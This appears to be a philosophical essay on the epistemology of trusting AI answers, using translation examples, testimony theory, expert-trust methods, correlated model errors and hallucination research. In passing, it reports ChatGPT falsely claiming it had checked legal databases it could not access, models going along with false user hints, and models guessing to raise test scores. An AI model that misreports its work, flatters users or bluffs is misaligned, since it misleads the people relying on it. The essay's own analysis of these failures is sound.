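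Tyler Burge based the right on reason instead. His Acceptance Principle, as Graham words it, gives people "a general, prima facie epistemic right" to accept what they take someone to be presenting as true, which means the right holds unless something defeats it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he argues that speech and writing indicate thought, that thought indicates a rational source, and that people can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

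Language models cast doubt on the claim that writing indicates thought. The claim was safe when only thinkers could write, but someone who knows that a program produced a text has reason to think it is a misleading sign of thought. The thought doesn't seem to belong to the people whose writing the model learned from, since none of them asserted that Ben's form is due after 1 March. A translation does have an obvious thinker behind it, the official who wrote the letter. Ben may well have a right to believe her, but that doesn't give him a right to assume that the translation conveys what she wrote.

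Burge's 1998 paper *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* extends his account beyond human speakers to mathematical proofs that depend on a computer. The best-known of these is the proof of the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a program that worked through well over a thousand cases, far too many to check comfortably by hand. If the entitlement extends to the machine's output, mathematicians can be warranted in accepting such a result without first establishing that the machine is reliable, much as they accept a colleague's word.

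At the time, Burge thought that a warrant from someone else's word could be a priori, meaning that it does not derive from sense experience. On that view, a mathematician could rely on a computer without turning mathematics into an experimental science. Graham reports that Burge had changed his mind by 2011. He now holds that such warrants are always at least partly empirical, because people have to perceive the words before they can accept them. But he still holds that the hearer need not infer that the source is reliable, so this change doesn't by itself remove the entitlement to rely on a machine.

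The extension is easier to accept for a proof program than for a chatbot. Programmers chose the proof program's instructions to give correct results, so its output had a rational source, and a false result would have meant a mistake in the program or a fault in the computer. A language model can produce a false sentence even when nothing has broken down. For example, the same process wrote "after" correctly in Ana's translation and incorrectly in Ben's.

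### Is the output testimony?

Positive Reasons and Presumptive Right both concern speakers, and many philosophers would deny that Emil's translator is one. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this denial: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust. On a common view, people merely rely on machines rather than trust them, because only a person can betray someone. Pritchard, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, denies for other reasons that AI deserves trust. Even Lackey, whose idea of hearer testimony seemed to fit a program, holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons.

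The denial may matter less than it seems. Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but she thinks a passenger who learns that an announcement is automated still has a good basis for believing it. A source can therefore justify beliefs without testifying.

Freiman first proposed a separate category, "technology-based belief", for cases in which a nonhuman source provides content in ordinary sentences. The later proposal, "AI-testimony", has three conditions: the output must state something that can be true or false, the system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and people must experience it as similar to human output. Emil's translation meets all three. But naming the category doesn't settle whether he needs a reason to believe what he reads, and Iizuka complains that no one has worked out when technology-based beliefs are justified.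 Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that inventing concepts helps much and proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while keeping track of the relevant differences.

Christopher Green thinks that machine testimony is genuine. As Iizuka reports his test, a machine's output is testimony if the person who believes it has the same epistemic state, content, abilities and experience as someone who believes a human speaker. Emil's case meets this test, because he would have read the sentence in the same way if a bilingual librarian had typed it. But the test concerns the recipient, whereas Reid and Burge ground the right to believe partly in what the source is like. Emil could therefore lack a default right to believe the sentence even if Green is right to call it testimony.

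*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that readers care about the thinking that produced a text, perhaps more than about the text itself, and that as of 2025 no such thinking produces a language model's text. The argument is persuasive for a letter of condolence but less so for a deadline, because Emil wants to know when the form is due and cares little about the thinking behind the answer.

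Some philosophers think a machine cannot vouch for a statement. On the *assurance view*, people who tell someone something also guarantee that it is true, and this guarantee helps to justify the hearer's belief even though it is not evidence. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, treat testimony as a human institution in which speakers know that others depend on them and lose credibility if they mislead. Because chatbots are not bound by these norms, Álvarez and Espinosa reject even the label "quasi-testimony" for their output. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

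Lackey's objection to the assurance view also weakens this case against machines. Suppose a woman tells her friend that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The woman has guaranteed nothing to Evelyn. But if Evelyn knows as much about the woman as the friend does, she seems just as justified in believing that the shop is open. If Evelyn's belief is no less justified without a guarantee, it is hard to see why Emil's would be. Responsibility could still matter indirectly, because a firm that had to compensate Ben for a late form would probably test its translator more thoroughly. But then the firm's responsibility is evidence that the translator is reliable, and Emil could use it as a reason only if he knew about it.

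A further argument is that a source cannot pass on what it lacks. On the *transmission view*, a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. This is an example of a *counter-closure* principle, which says that a belief based on inference or testimony can be known or justified only if its source is too. If language models have no beliefs, they know nothing, so nobody could gain testimonial knowledge from them. On the *inheritance view*, the evidence that justifies the speaker's belief also justifies the hearer's, so a model without beliefs would have no justification to pass on.

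Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who does not believe in human evolution. She has read the textbooks and teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils seem to learn this from her, although she does not know it herself because she does not believe it. If that is right, a model's lack of beliefs need not stop people from learning from it. But the example depends on the textbooks, because a teacher who made up her lessons would not give her pupils knowledge even when she happened to be right. Stella's case therefore supports learning from a model only when the model reliably passes on what competent people have written.

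### Reading the answer like an instrument

If the output is not testimony, it may be more like a thermometer reading. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reaches this comparison through a claim about meaning. According to the leading theories, words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, from the conventions speakers follow, or from the right causal links to the world. Mallory argues that chatbots have none of these, so their sentences are literally meaningless. On this view, users give the sentences meaning by pretending that a character is speaking, much as a child pretends that a doll is a baby, and they need not be deluded to do so.

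People can learn about the real world from such a game. Someone using a pocket calculator treats the marks on its display as an answer, and learns the sum because the marks reliably match the results of arithmetic. A Ouija board produces words that have no such connection with the facts. On this view, Emil needs his translator to be more like the calculator than the Ouija board, and he cannot learn from the make-believe whether it is.

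Treating the output as a reading changes what Emil needs, and Iizuka takes the new conditions from Ernest Sosa. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some ground for assuming that it is, such as a run of good results or a recommendation. Users have no default right to believe an instrument. For example, nobody should trust a thermometer found in a ditch just because they have no reason to doubt it. But Sosa lets the ground come from other people's testimony, which Positive Reasons ultimately does not allow. If a librarian had told Emil that the translator was good, he could rely on her word without circularity, because a person would be vouching for the machine.

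No clock is perfectly accurate, but someone who looks at one and believes that it is about five to two can tolerate an error of a few seconds. Ben cannot allow for a similar error in the translation, because his form is due either before 1 March or after it.

Iizuka divides beliefs based on chatbot answers by how the user treats the output. A user who takes an answer at face value treats the system as a testifier, and the conditions for believing testimony apply. A user who works out something else from the answer treats the system as an instrument. The system then needs to behave consistently, and the user needs to know how it behaves. For example, an owner can tell the time from a clock that is always ten minutes fast if they know that it is. In Iizuka's example, ChatGPT translates philosophy into Japanese and often renders "defeat", in the technical sense of defeating a justification,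 with a word for losing a contest or a lawsuit. A philosopher who knows this can substitute the right word.

If Ben's translator always swapped "before" and "after", and he knew it, he could work out the right deadline. But it made the mistake only once, so there is no pattern for him to correct. He and the others take the sentences they are given at face value, which on Iizuka's scheme means they are treating the translator as a testifier. So their case again depends on whether believing testimony requires positive reasons.

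### What most users have heard

Unlike Emil, most chatbot users have heard that chatbots make things up, and many products carry a warning. Presumptive Right applies only to hearers who have no undefeated defeater. A non-reductionist could therefore extend the principle to machines and still have to deny its protection to nearly everyone who uses them.

This argument is harder to resist than the earlier ones because it does not depend on whether models testify or have anything like the truthfulness Reid describes. DuVall concludes that immediate and automatic trust in language models is unjustified on reductionist, non-reductionist and hybrid theories, but also argues that a model can count as a credible expert in the right conditions.

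The obvious reply is that people also lie, misremember and repeat rumours, and everyone knows it. If knowing this were enough to remove the right to believe them, nobody would have a presumptive right to believe anybody. Non-reductionists must therefore say that knowing a source is sometimes wrong is not enough. The principle supports them, since a defeater has to indicate that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true. Knowing that a translator gets one letter in fifty wrong does not indicate this, because any given translation is still very likely to be right.

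But a user who has heard only that chatbots make things up cannot tell whether they invent one answer in fifty or one in three. With people, we learn from experience both that they go wrong and roughly how often. Someone whom a stranger once sent the wrong way has usually followed plenty of good directions too. A user can hear the warning about chatbots, however, without having any such experience of them. If the visitor looking for her hotel had read in a guidebook that people in this city invent directions when they don't know the way, she would no longer be justified in simply believing the first person she asked, even if people there rarely did this.

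Users also differ in how well they can filter out errors. Iizuka gives a simple model of what filtering is worth. Let *a* be the probability that the system's statement is true. Let *b* be the probability that the recipient judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that the statement is true and the recipient believes it is *ab*. The probability that it is false and the recipient believes it anyway is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement is true, given that the recipient believes it, is

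*ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)].

If the system is right 60% of the time and the recipient judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers the recipient accepts are correct. Good judgment can therefore make up for an unreliable source. But Ben cannot read the letter, and a fluent sentence with one wrong word gives him no sign of the error. If he does no better than chance, *b* is 50% and the formula reduces to *a*. His beliefs are then only as reliable as his translator, so a warning about the translator should worry him more than someone who can catch most of its mistakes.

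People may not be much better at filtering what other people tell them, if the psychologists who doubt our ability to spot falsehood are right. In that case, listeners in ordinary life avoid false beliefs mainly because speakers are usually right. The warning gives users reason to doubt that chatbots are usually right.

A user may be able to answer the warning. Suppose Ana has heard that chatbots make things up, but AI translations have served her well for years. If this experience is enough to defeat the defeater, she regains her right to believe. A non-reductionist can add that it might be enough even if it is too thin to meet the reductionist's standard of justifying her belief alone. Similarly, the news that Ben's neighbour had read the wrong letter would only remove an objection to Ben's belief, and his original justification would still support it.

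The distinction is sound, but it makes little difference here, because the warning is about how often chatbots are right. To answer it, Ana needs some reason to think that her translator is right often enough about letters like hers. A local reductionist asks for much the same thing. The two sides can still disagree about how strong the reason must be and whether it may rest on other people's word, but they agree that a user who has heard the warning needs some reason.

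Emil has not heard the warning, so if he had a presumptive right, he still has it. A user who has heard the warning loses that right unless they have good experience to set against it. Knowing less can also leave a hearer better placed when the speaker is a person. A child who has not yet learned that adults lie may be justified in believing something that an older child should question. Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require hearers to watch for defeaters. On their version, Emil is justified only if he would have noticed a warning if one had been on the screen.

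## What evidence do you have when you cannot check the answer itself?

Ben cannot check the English sentence against the original letter, but he can look for evidence about the translator. He could read reviews of it, try it on a text he already understands, or run his letter through a different translator. People do much the same with doctors and mechanics, whose work they cannot judge directly.

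In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He thought that what a hearer learns about a speaker matters whether or not people have a default right to believe others, so he did not have to settle that question first. Suppose your eyes are closed and you hear a man naming the make and colour of each passing car. You may have some right to believe him, but you lose it if you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

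Much of what experts say is *esoteric*, meaning that a layperson cannot tell whether it is true. Statements that a layperson can assess are *exoteric*. Ben understands every word of his translation, but the claim that it is accurate is esoteric for him.

### What a layperson can go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

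Someone who cannot follow the arguments can sometimes still tell who is arguing better. If one expert answers every objection and her rival answers none, that is some sign that she knows more. But Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give too. He cites Scott Brewer, who thinks an expert's manner is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. There is such a market for a chatbot's manner, and developers use human feedback to improve the tone of the output as well as its quality. If Ben asked his translator to defend the word "after", he could easily get a fluent defence even if the word were wrong.

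Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because established experts certify people who have learned the methods and facts those experts accept. The nearest equivalent for a model is a published test score. Ben would need a score showing how well the version he used handles texts like official correspondence in the language of his letter.

Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs as evidence that interests matter. In that study, 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Nobody at the firm behind Ben's translator gains anything if he posts his form late, but the firm does gain if people think its product is accurate. Ben therefore has more reason to discount its advertising than to suspect bias in this translated sentence.

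Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that people who cannot judge an expert's answers at first can sometimes check them later, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, people who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. Many translations also become checkable later, for example when a train leaves at the translated time. But users learn only of errors that have visible consequences, so a translator's record may look better than it is.

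*Experts* reaches a mixed conclusion because laypeople often cannot find an expert's track record when they need it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, and argues that they should also stop trying to choose between the experts.

### Do the usual methods work on chatbots?

In a paper about Wikipedia, Magnus first described five methods that people use to decide whether to believe something they read online. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) argues that chatbots frustrate all five. Its main example is the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", a name that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it replied that it had no information. When he asked first about inductive risk, a related, much-discussed topic, and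 then how the thesis was connected to it, ChatGPT gave him several paragraphs that were often badly wrong.

Magnus reports that the example worked with ChatGPT 3.5 from the model's release through the end of 2023. Models have since become stronger, and many chatbots now search the web and cite what they find, so some of the methods may work better than they did then.

One method is to rely on authority, believing a claim because it comes from an established source. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be such a source because it has a model of what people write but no separate model of the world. In one case he mentions, a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

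Search can repair this failure. A chatbot that queries a legal database can return real cases, and the reader can rely on the court's authority instead of the chatbot's. But Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epistemic Alignment* that a cited source may not exist, the reader may be unable to open it, or it may not support the claim. Readers who follow the link are checking the answer, while those who don't are still trusting the chatbot about what the source contains, and a citation may reassure them even if it is irrelevant. A citation would not help Ben, because the only source for his translation is the letter he cannot read.

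Users can also judge an answer by its style. A writer who sounds like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up a subject's facts while learning to talk about it. Magnus argues that this inference fails for chatbots, because training on expert prose teaches a model to write like an expert whether or not the content is right. It still fails for stronger models. Style is evidence of accuracy only if accurate sources write differently from inaccurate ones. Ana's and Chloe's translators produce the same sentence, so style cannot distinguish them.

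People also ask whether the content is plausible. In one of Magnus's exchanges, ChatGPT wrote that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can tell from the name alone that this is wrong. Magnus accepts implausibility as a reason to reject a chatbot's answer, but he does not accept plausibility as a reason to believe one. A person's sincere assertion of something plausible may justify belief when little is at stake, but he thinks a chatbot's output does not distinguish assertion from guesswork.

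Better models probably make this test less useful, because their remaining errors are less likely to be absurd. Ben might have found it odd that a pension office wanted its form back *after* a certain date, since forms are usually due before one. But an office might have a reason, such as needing figures for a year that ends in February. Ana's letter really did say "after", so the same suspicion would have led her to doubt a correct translation.

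*Track-record checking* means testing a source on what you already know before trusting it on the rest. Magnus, who calls this "calibration", explains that it works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if they stopped being reliable exactly where your own knowledge ends. He thinks a chatbot's success on one topic is little evidence that it will be right on the next. ChatGPT could explain inductive risk well and then get a related thesis wrong, so a philosopher who had tested it on inductive risk would have trusted it too much.

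The problem may be worse than he suggests, because a model may be more likely to fail where the user's knowledge ends. People tend to know about things that many others have written about, and models are trained on more text about those things. If you test a model on familiar topics, you will tend to overestimate how well it does on obscure ones. Search helps when a chatbot can find the few papers that mention the thesis, but not when nobody has published the answer.

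Translation is better suited to track-record checking, because Ana can test her translator on official leaflets that have a published English version. Suppose she tries twenty leaflets, and a good translator gets one text in fifty wrong while a bad one gets one in ten wrong. The good translator has a 67% chance of making no errors (0.98 to the power of 20), and the bad one has a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20). If she first thought her translator was equally likely to be good or bad, twenty correct translations should make her about 85% confident that it is good. This is useful evidence if her letter is no harder than the leaflets and the developer hasn't changed the model since. Magnus stresses that chatbots are "moving targets", because engineers can adjust them even between major updates.

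The remaining method is sampling, which means consulting several sources and believing only what appears in more than one. Magnus asks why anyone willing to consult traditional sources would also need the chatbot. One fair answer is that a chatbot can quickly find sources the user would have missed. Clark and colleagues argue that few libraries or search engines can compete with language models in speed or in the range of questions they can answer. Magnus also claims that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, but whether that is true depends on how often chatbots make the same mistakes.

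### How much is agreement worth?

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that a thousand followers agree with him should not make anyone more confident that he is right. Similarly, a fourth person repeating a rumour adds no support for it if all four heard it from the same source.

He puts the point in terms of probability. Suppose one source, X, believes a claim H, and you then learn that another source, Y, believes it too. This gives you more reason to believe H only if

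P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Dividing the left side by the right gives the factor by which Y's agreement should multiply the odds you give to H. A blind follower agrees with X whether or not H is true, so both sides are 1 and the odds stay the same. Y's agreement also gives you no evidence about H if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

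In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that the formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If a careful doctor has adopted a colleague's diagnosis, her decision to trust that colleague is some evidence that the diagnosis is right. This is consistent with the inequality, because a doctor who chooses well is more likely to agree with a correct diagnosis than with an incorrect one.

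Suppose a user puts the same 1,000 questions to two models, each of which answers 900 correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 810 questions and both are wrong on 10. If two wrong answers match one time in five, the models give the same wrong answer on 2 of those 10. They agree on 812 questions and are right on 810 of them, so agreement raises the user's confidence from 90% to about 99.8%.

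Suppose instead that when one model is wrong, the other repeats its error 60% of the time and otherwise gives the right answer. Of the 100 questions in 1,000 that the user's usual model gets wrong, the new model repeats 60 errors and corrects 40. Since the new model also gets 900 right, both must be right on 860. They therefore agree on 920 questions and are right on 860 of those, or about 93.5%. Their agreement raises the odds that an answer is right from 9:1 to about 14:1, compared with 405:1 for independent models.

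The new model is still worth consulting because it can disagree. The two models give different answers to 80 questions, and each is right on half of those. Disagreement therefore lowers the user's confidence from 90% to 50%, which is a good reason to look for a human translator. Agreement raises it only to 93.5%, and 60 of the 100 errors are on questions where the models agree.

These cases differ in how often the models failed on the same question and how often their wrong answers matched. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures these separately. *Joint failure* is the number of questions both models fail divided by the number that at least one fails. *Error agreement* is how often their answers match when both fail. The table shows how confident the user should be when the two models agree.

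| | Wrong answers match one time in five | Wrong answers always match |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors are independent** | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| **Each model fails on 60% of the questions the other gets wrong** | 98.6% | 93.5% |

Agreement is still strong evidence if only one kind of overlap is high, but it loses most of its value when both are. Ben's question has only two likely answers, "before" and "after", so two wrong translations would nearly always match. How much he could learn from a second translator therefore depends mainly on whether it would get the same letter wrong.

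Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice tests, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The models matched substantially more often than that, and one closely related pair did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models that had the same developer, the same basic architecture or a similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that models may become less independent as they improve. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models will agree on the correct answer even when the key marks it wrong.

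*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper concludes that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one. The correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Forecasts are also a special case, because a surprising event can make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

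In the study of Pali translation by Metzger and colleagues, most passages with a known major error had one in only a single model's version, which seems to suggest that models usually don't share major errors. But a panel of AI models judged the translations, and it may have missed the mistakes that models tend to share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites research on this weakness of AI panels, titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

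Magnus was therefore roughly right about models that share most of their errors, but his claim is too strong for models in general. A user who wants a second opinion should get it from a different developer's model. Even then, a third and fourth model may add little, because they may share the errors the first two have in common.

### Should the AI's answer replace your own judgment?

So far the user has had no opinion about the answer. But users often have one, and the AI is better than they are at that kind of question. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that people should treat a human authority's judgment as *preemptive*, meaning that it replaces their own reasons for and against a claim instead of being added to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines whether the same holds for AI.

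The main argument for preemption is based on track records. If a source is more reliable than you are, mixing your judgment with its answers will make you less accurate. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a user answers 60 correctly, with independent errors. If the user always follows the AI, she gets 90 right, but if she sides with herself in half of their disagreements, she gets 75 right.

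But this shows only that she should not give her own opinion too much weight. She and the AI disagree on 42 of the questions, and the AI is right on 36 of those. If she weighs the evidence correctly, she will follow the AI every time, just as preemption requires. But she should be about 93% sure of an answer she agrees with and 86% sure of one she doesn't. If she discards her own opinion, she will be 90% sure of both and will not know which answers most need a second look.

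Preemption applies only to an *epistemic authority*, a source in a much better position than the user to know about the subject. On the standard view, an authority must know or understand more than the layperson, which rules out language models if they have no beliefs. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes Rico Hauswald's response to this problem in a paper from earlier that year. Hauswald observed that people's relationships with chatbots resemble their relationships with human authorities in several ways. He considered denying that models are authorities, accepting that they have beliefs, or revising the standard view, and chose to revise it. On his account, users defer to a model when they treat its outputs as strong enough indicators of truth to justify believing them. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected with the facts.

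One of Mizrahi's two arguments against granting models this status relies on Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Mizrahi argues that if models are bullshit machines, their outputs do not deserve the respect owed to an authority. Hauswald replies in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with a paper titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, which is a good question. A human expert's concern for truth is part of the reason to expect accurate answers. If a model lacks that concern, its users need another reason, as they would with any instrument, and test results may provide one.

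Mizrahi also argues that models cannot take responsibility for their outputs or answer for their mistakes, and Sparrow et al. share this concern. This may be a good reason not to give a model the respect we give a doctor who stands by her diagnosis, but, as with the assurance view, it is a weaker reason not to believe what the model says.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that an AI system can have genuine expertise, and argues against a duty to rely on accurate predictions. Goldman (2001) defined experts partly by how many true beliefs they have, which would exclude a model without beliefs no matter how often it was right. DuVall therefore considers that definition outdated for language models and tests them against eleven other criteria. By contrast, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues,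 2026) holds that an AI system can give justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. For a user deciding whether to defer, this reliability matters more than whether the system counts as an expert.

Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects preemption. A system may not have considered something that the user knows, and a good record can lead people to assume that it has. If doctors set aside their own reasoning for a diagnosis that comes without an explanation, they may also lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. On the *total evidence* view that he prefers, the AI's answer is a strong reason to add to the user's own. Users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their trust in four situations:

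- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system has probably not considered.

In practice, this is close to a moderate form of preemption. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends preemption for human authorities but allows people to disagree with them in limited cases. Lange adds that few current AI systems meet the conditions for being an authority, which include sustained accuracy in their domain and some way for users to tell when to stop deferring.

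Ben has no opinion about the grammar of his letter, so for most purposes the translator has nothing to preempt. But suppose he remembers that last year's form was due in February. The translator had only this year's letter to work from, so Ben has evidence that it lacked, and on Lange's view he should reconsider. Lange suggests that users can give the AI such evidence and ask again. But Clark and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to accept what users tell them even when it is false. If the translator would switch to "before" whenever a user hinted at it, whatever the letter said, its agreement would be no better evidence than the agreement of the guru's followers. Ben would learn more by pasting the letter into another translator without mentioning last year's form.

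## How reliable are AI answers, and on which questions?

Ana and Ben have objective justification only if their translator is right often enough to be a good guide to the truth, and judging that requires a figure for its accuracy. In their story, the translator was simply assumed to get nearly all "such letters" right, without any account of which letters those are. It might do well on letters from pension offices but badly on letters from courts, or well in Spanish but badly in Pali.

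A single accuracy figure can hide such differences. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, of which 9,500 are common and 500 are rare, such as questions about an obscure by-law or a language with few written texts. It gets 98.4% of the common questions right and 70% of the rare ones. That is 152 mistakes on the common questions and 150 on the rare ones, so the model is right about 97% of the time overall. Its developer could truthfully advertise that figure, but a user with a rare question has a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer, about ten times the overall error rate.

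This user may not know that the question is rare. People with an unusual illness ask about it the same way others ask about flu, and the answers are just as fluent. The overall figure also depends on who is asking. If rare questions made up 20% of the total instead of 5%, the same model's overall accuracy would fall from 97% to about 93%. Another model might be right 97% of the time on both kinds of question. It would have the same overall score as the first, but would be far better for anyone with a rare question.

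### Which process did the user rely on?

Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, so they have to decide which of these figures matters. The process that produced Ben's belief can be described as reading, asking an AI, asking this model, or asking this model about an official letter in a particular language. All four descriptions are true, and each has a different success rate. In the example of the 10,000 questions, a user with a rare question relied on a process that is right 97% of the time if the process is "asking this model", but 70% of the time if it is "asking this model about something rare". If justification required 90%, the user would be justified under the first description but not the second.

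This is the generality problem, which also made it hard for reliabilists to give a verdict on Chloe. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that a solution must choose the description on principle, give plausible verdicts and stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. The broadest descriptions give Ana and Chloe the same standing, while the narrowest make justification no different from correctness, because they pick out a process that happens only once and so has a success rate of either 100% or 0%.

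A natural compromise is to keep narrowing the description of a question until narrowing it further no longer changes the error rate. We should separate common questions from rare ones, because the model does much worse on the rare ones, but we need not separate questions asked on Mondays from those asked on Tuesdays. The categories should also be ones that a person could apply without already knowing whether the answer is true. Otherwise, we could divide the questions into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, which changes the error rate the most but brings us back to rates of 0% and 100%.

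It then matters who that person is. A linguist might recognise the language of Ben's letter as one that models handle badly, while Ben doesn't know this. If only Ben's own categories count, he uses the same process as everyone who pastes in a foreign letter. If the linguist's categories count too, Ben may lack objective justification because of a fact he doesn't know about the language. Including the linguist's categories fits objective justification better, since a good guide is supposed to be good whether or not the user can tell. It also means that users can lose objective justification by moving to a harder question without noticing.

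Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer would ideally have an accuracy figure for questions like theirs, but the more narrowly testers define those questions, the fewer of them they are likely to have tried. If a model translated twenty test letters in Ben's language without a mistake, its true accuracy could still be as low as 86%, because a model with that accuracy would translate all twenty correctly about one time in twenty. A figure from thousands of letters in all languages would be more precise, but it might not apply to his language.

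### Why models guess

Errors tend to be more common on rare facts, and there is a statistical explanation for this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. They prove that training a model only on true statements does not generally ensure that it produces only true statements. A model could avoid error by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training documents word for word, but neither would achieve the aim of pretraining, which is to approximate the full range of text that people produce.

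The proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Mix valid statements with an equal number of plausible errors chosen at random. Then use the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. When the sorting goes wrong, the model has either given too much probability to a falsehood or too little to a truth. Since probabilities must add up to 1, what it withholds from truths tends to go to falsehoods, which it will then sometimes produce. The result is

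rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting errors) − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of possible valid statements and *E* the number of possible errors. The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. For birthdays *V*/*E* is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if a model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly and *δ* is negligible, at least 19% of the birthday statements it produces will be false.

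How well a model can sort true statements from false ones depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words, but learning a million birthdays doesn't help a model work out the next one. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already derived a simpler bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. After pretraining, the hallucination rate should be at least as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reason is that when many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all.

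Errors also have causes other than rarity. DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time, although the right answer is 1 and the word was in the question. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts what the user supplied. Ben's mistranslation is intrinsic because the right deadline was in the letter he pasted. Models can also get common questions wrong because the training text contains errors, and a misconception that enough people repeat will appear in it often.

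These bounds apply to models fresh from pretraining. Developers then train them further, often to reduce hallucination, and a model can learn to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this further training because most tests reward guessing. The usual test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

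Suppose two versions of a model take a 100-question test. Both can answer 60 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The version that abstains when unsure scores 60. The version that always guesses averages 64 points and 36 wrong answers. A developer who wants the higher score will choose the second version. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second version would average 28, and the developer would choose the first. A guess would then raise the expected score only if it were more likely than not to be right.

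Kalai and colleagues think that special tests for hallucination will not be enough as long as the main tests keep rewarding guesses, so they recommend changing how the main tests award points. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, has partly done this. In its main ranking of models, accuracy on a test of factual knowledge counts for 10% of the score, and not hallucinating on that test counts for another 5%. On this part of the ranking, the version that abstains would earn 11 out of 15 points, and the version that guesses would earn 6.4.

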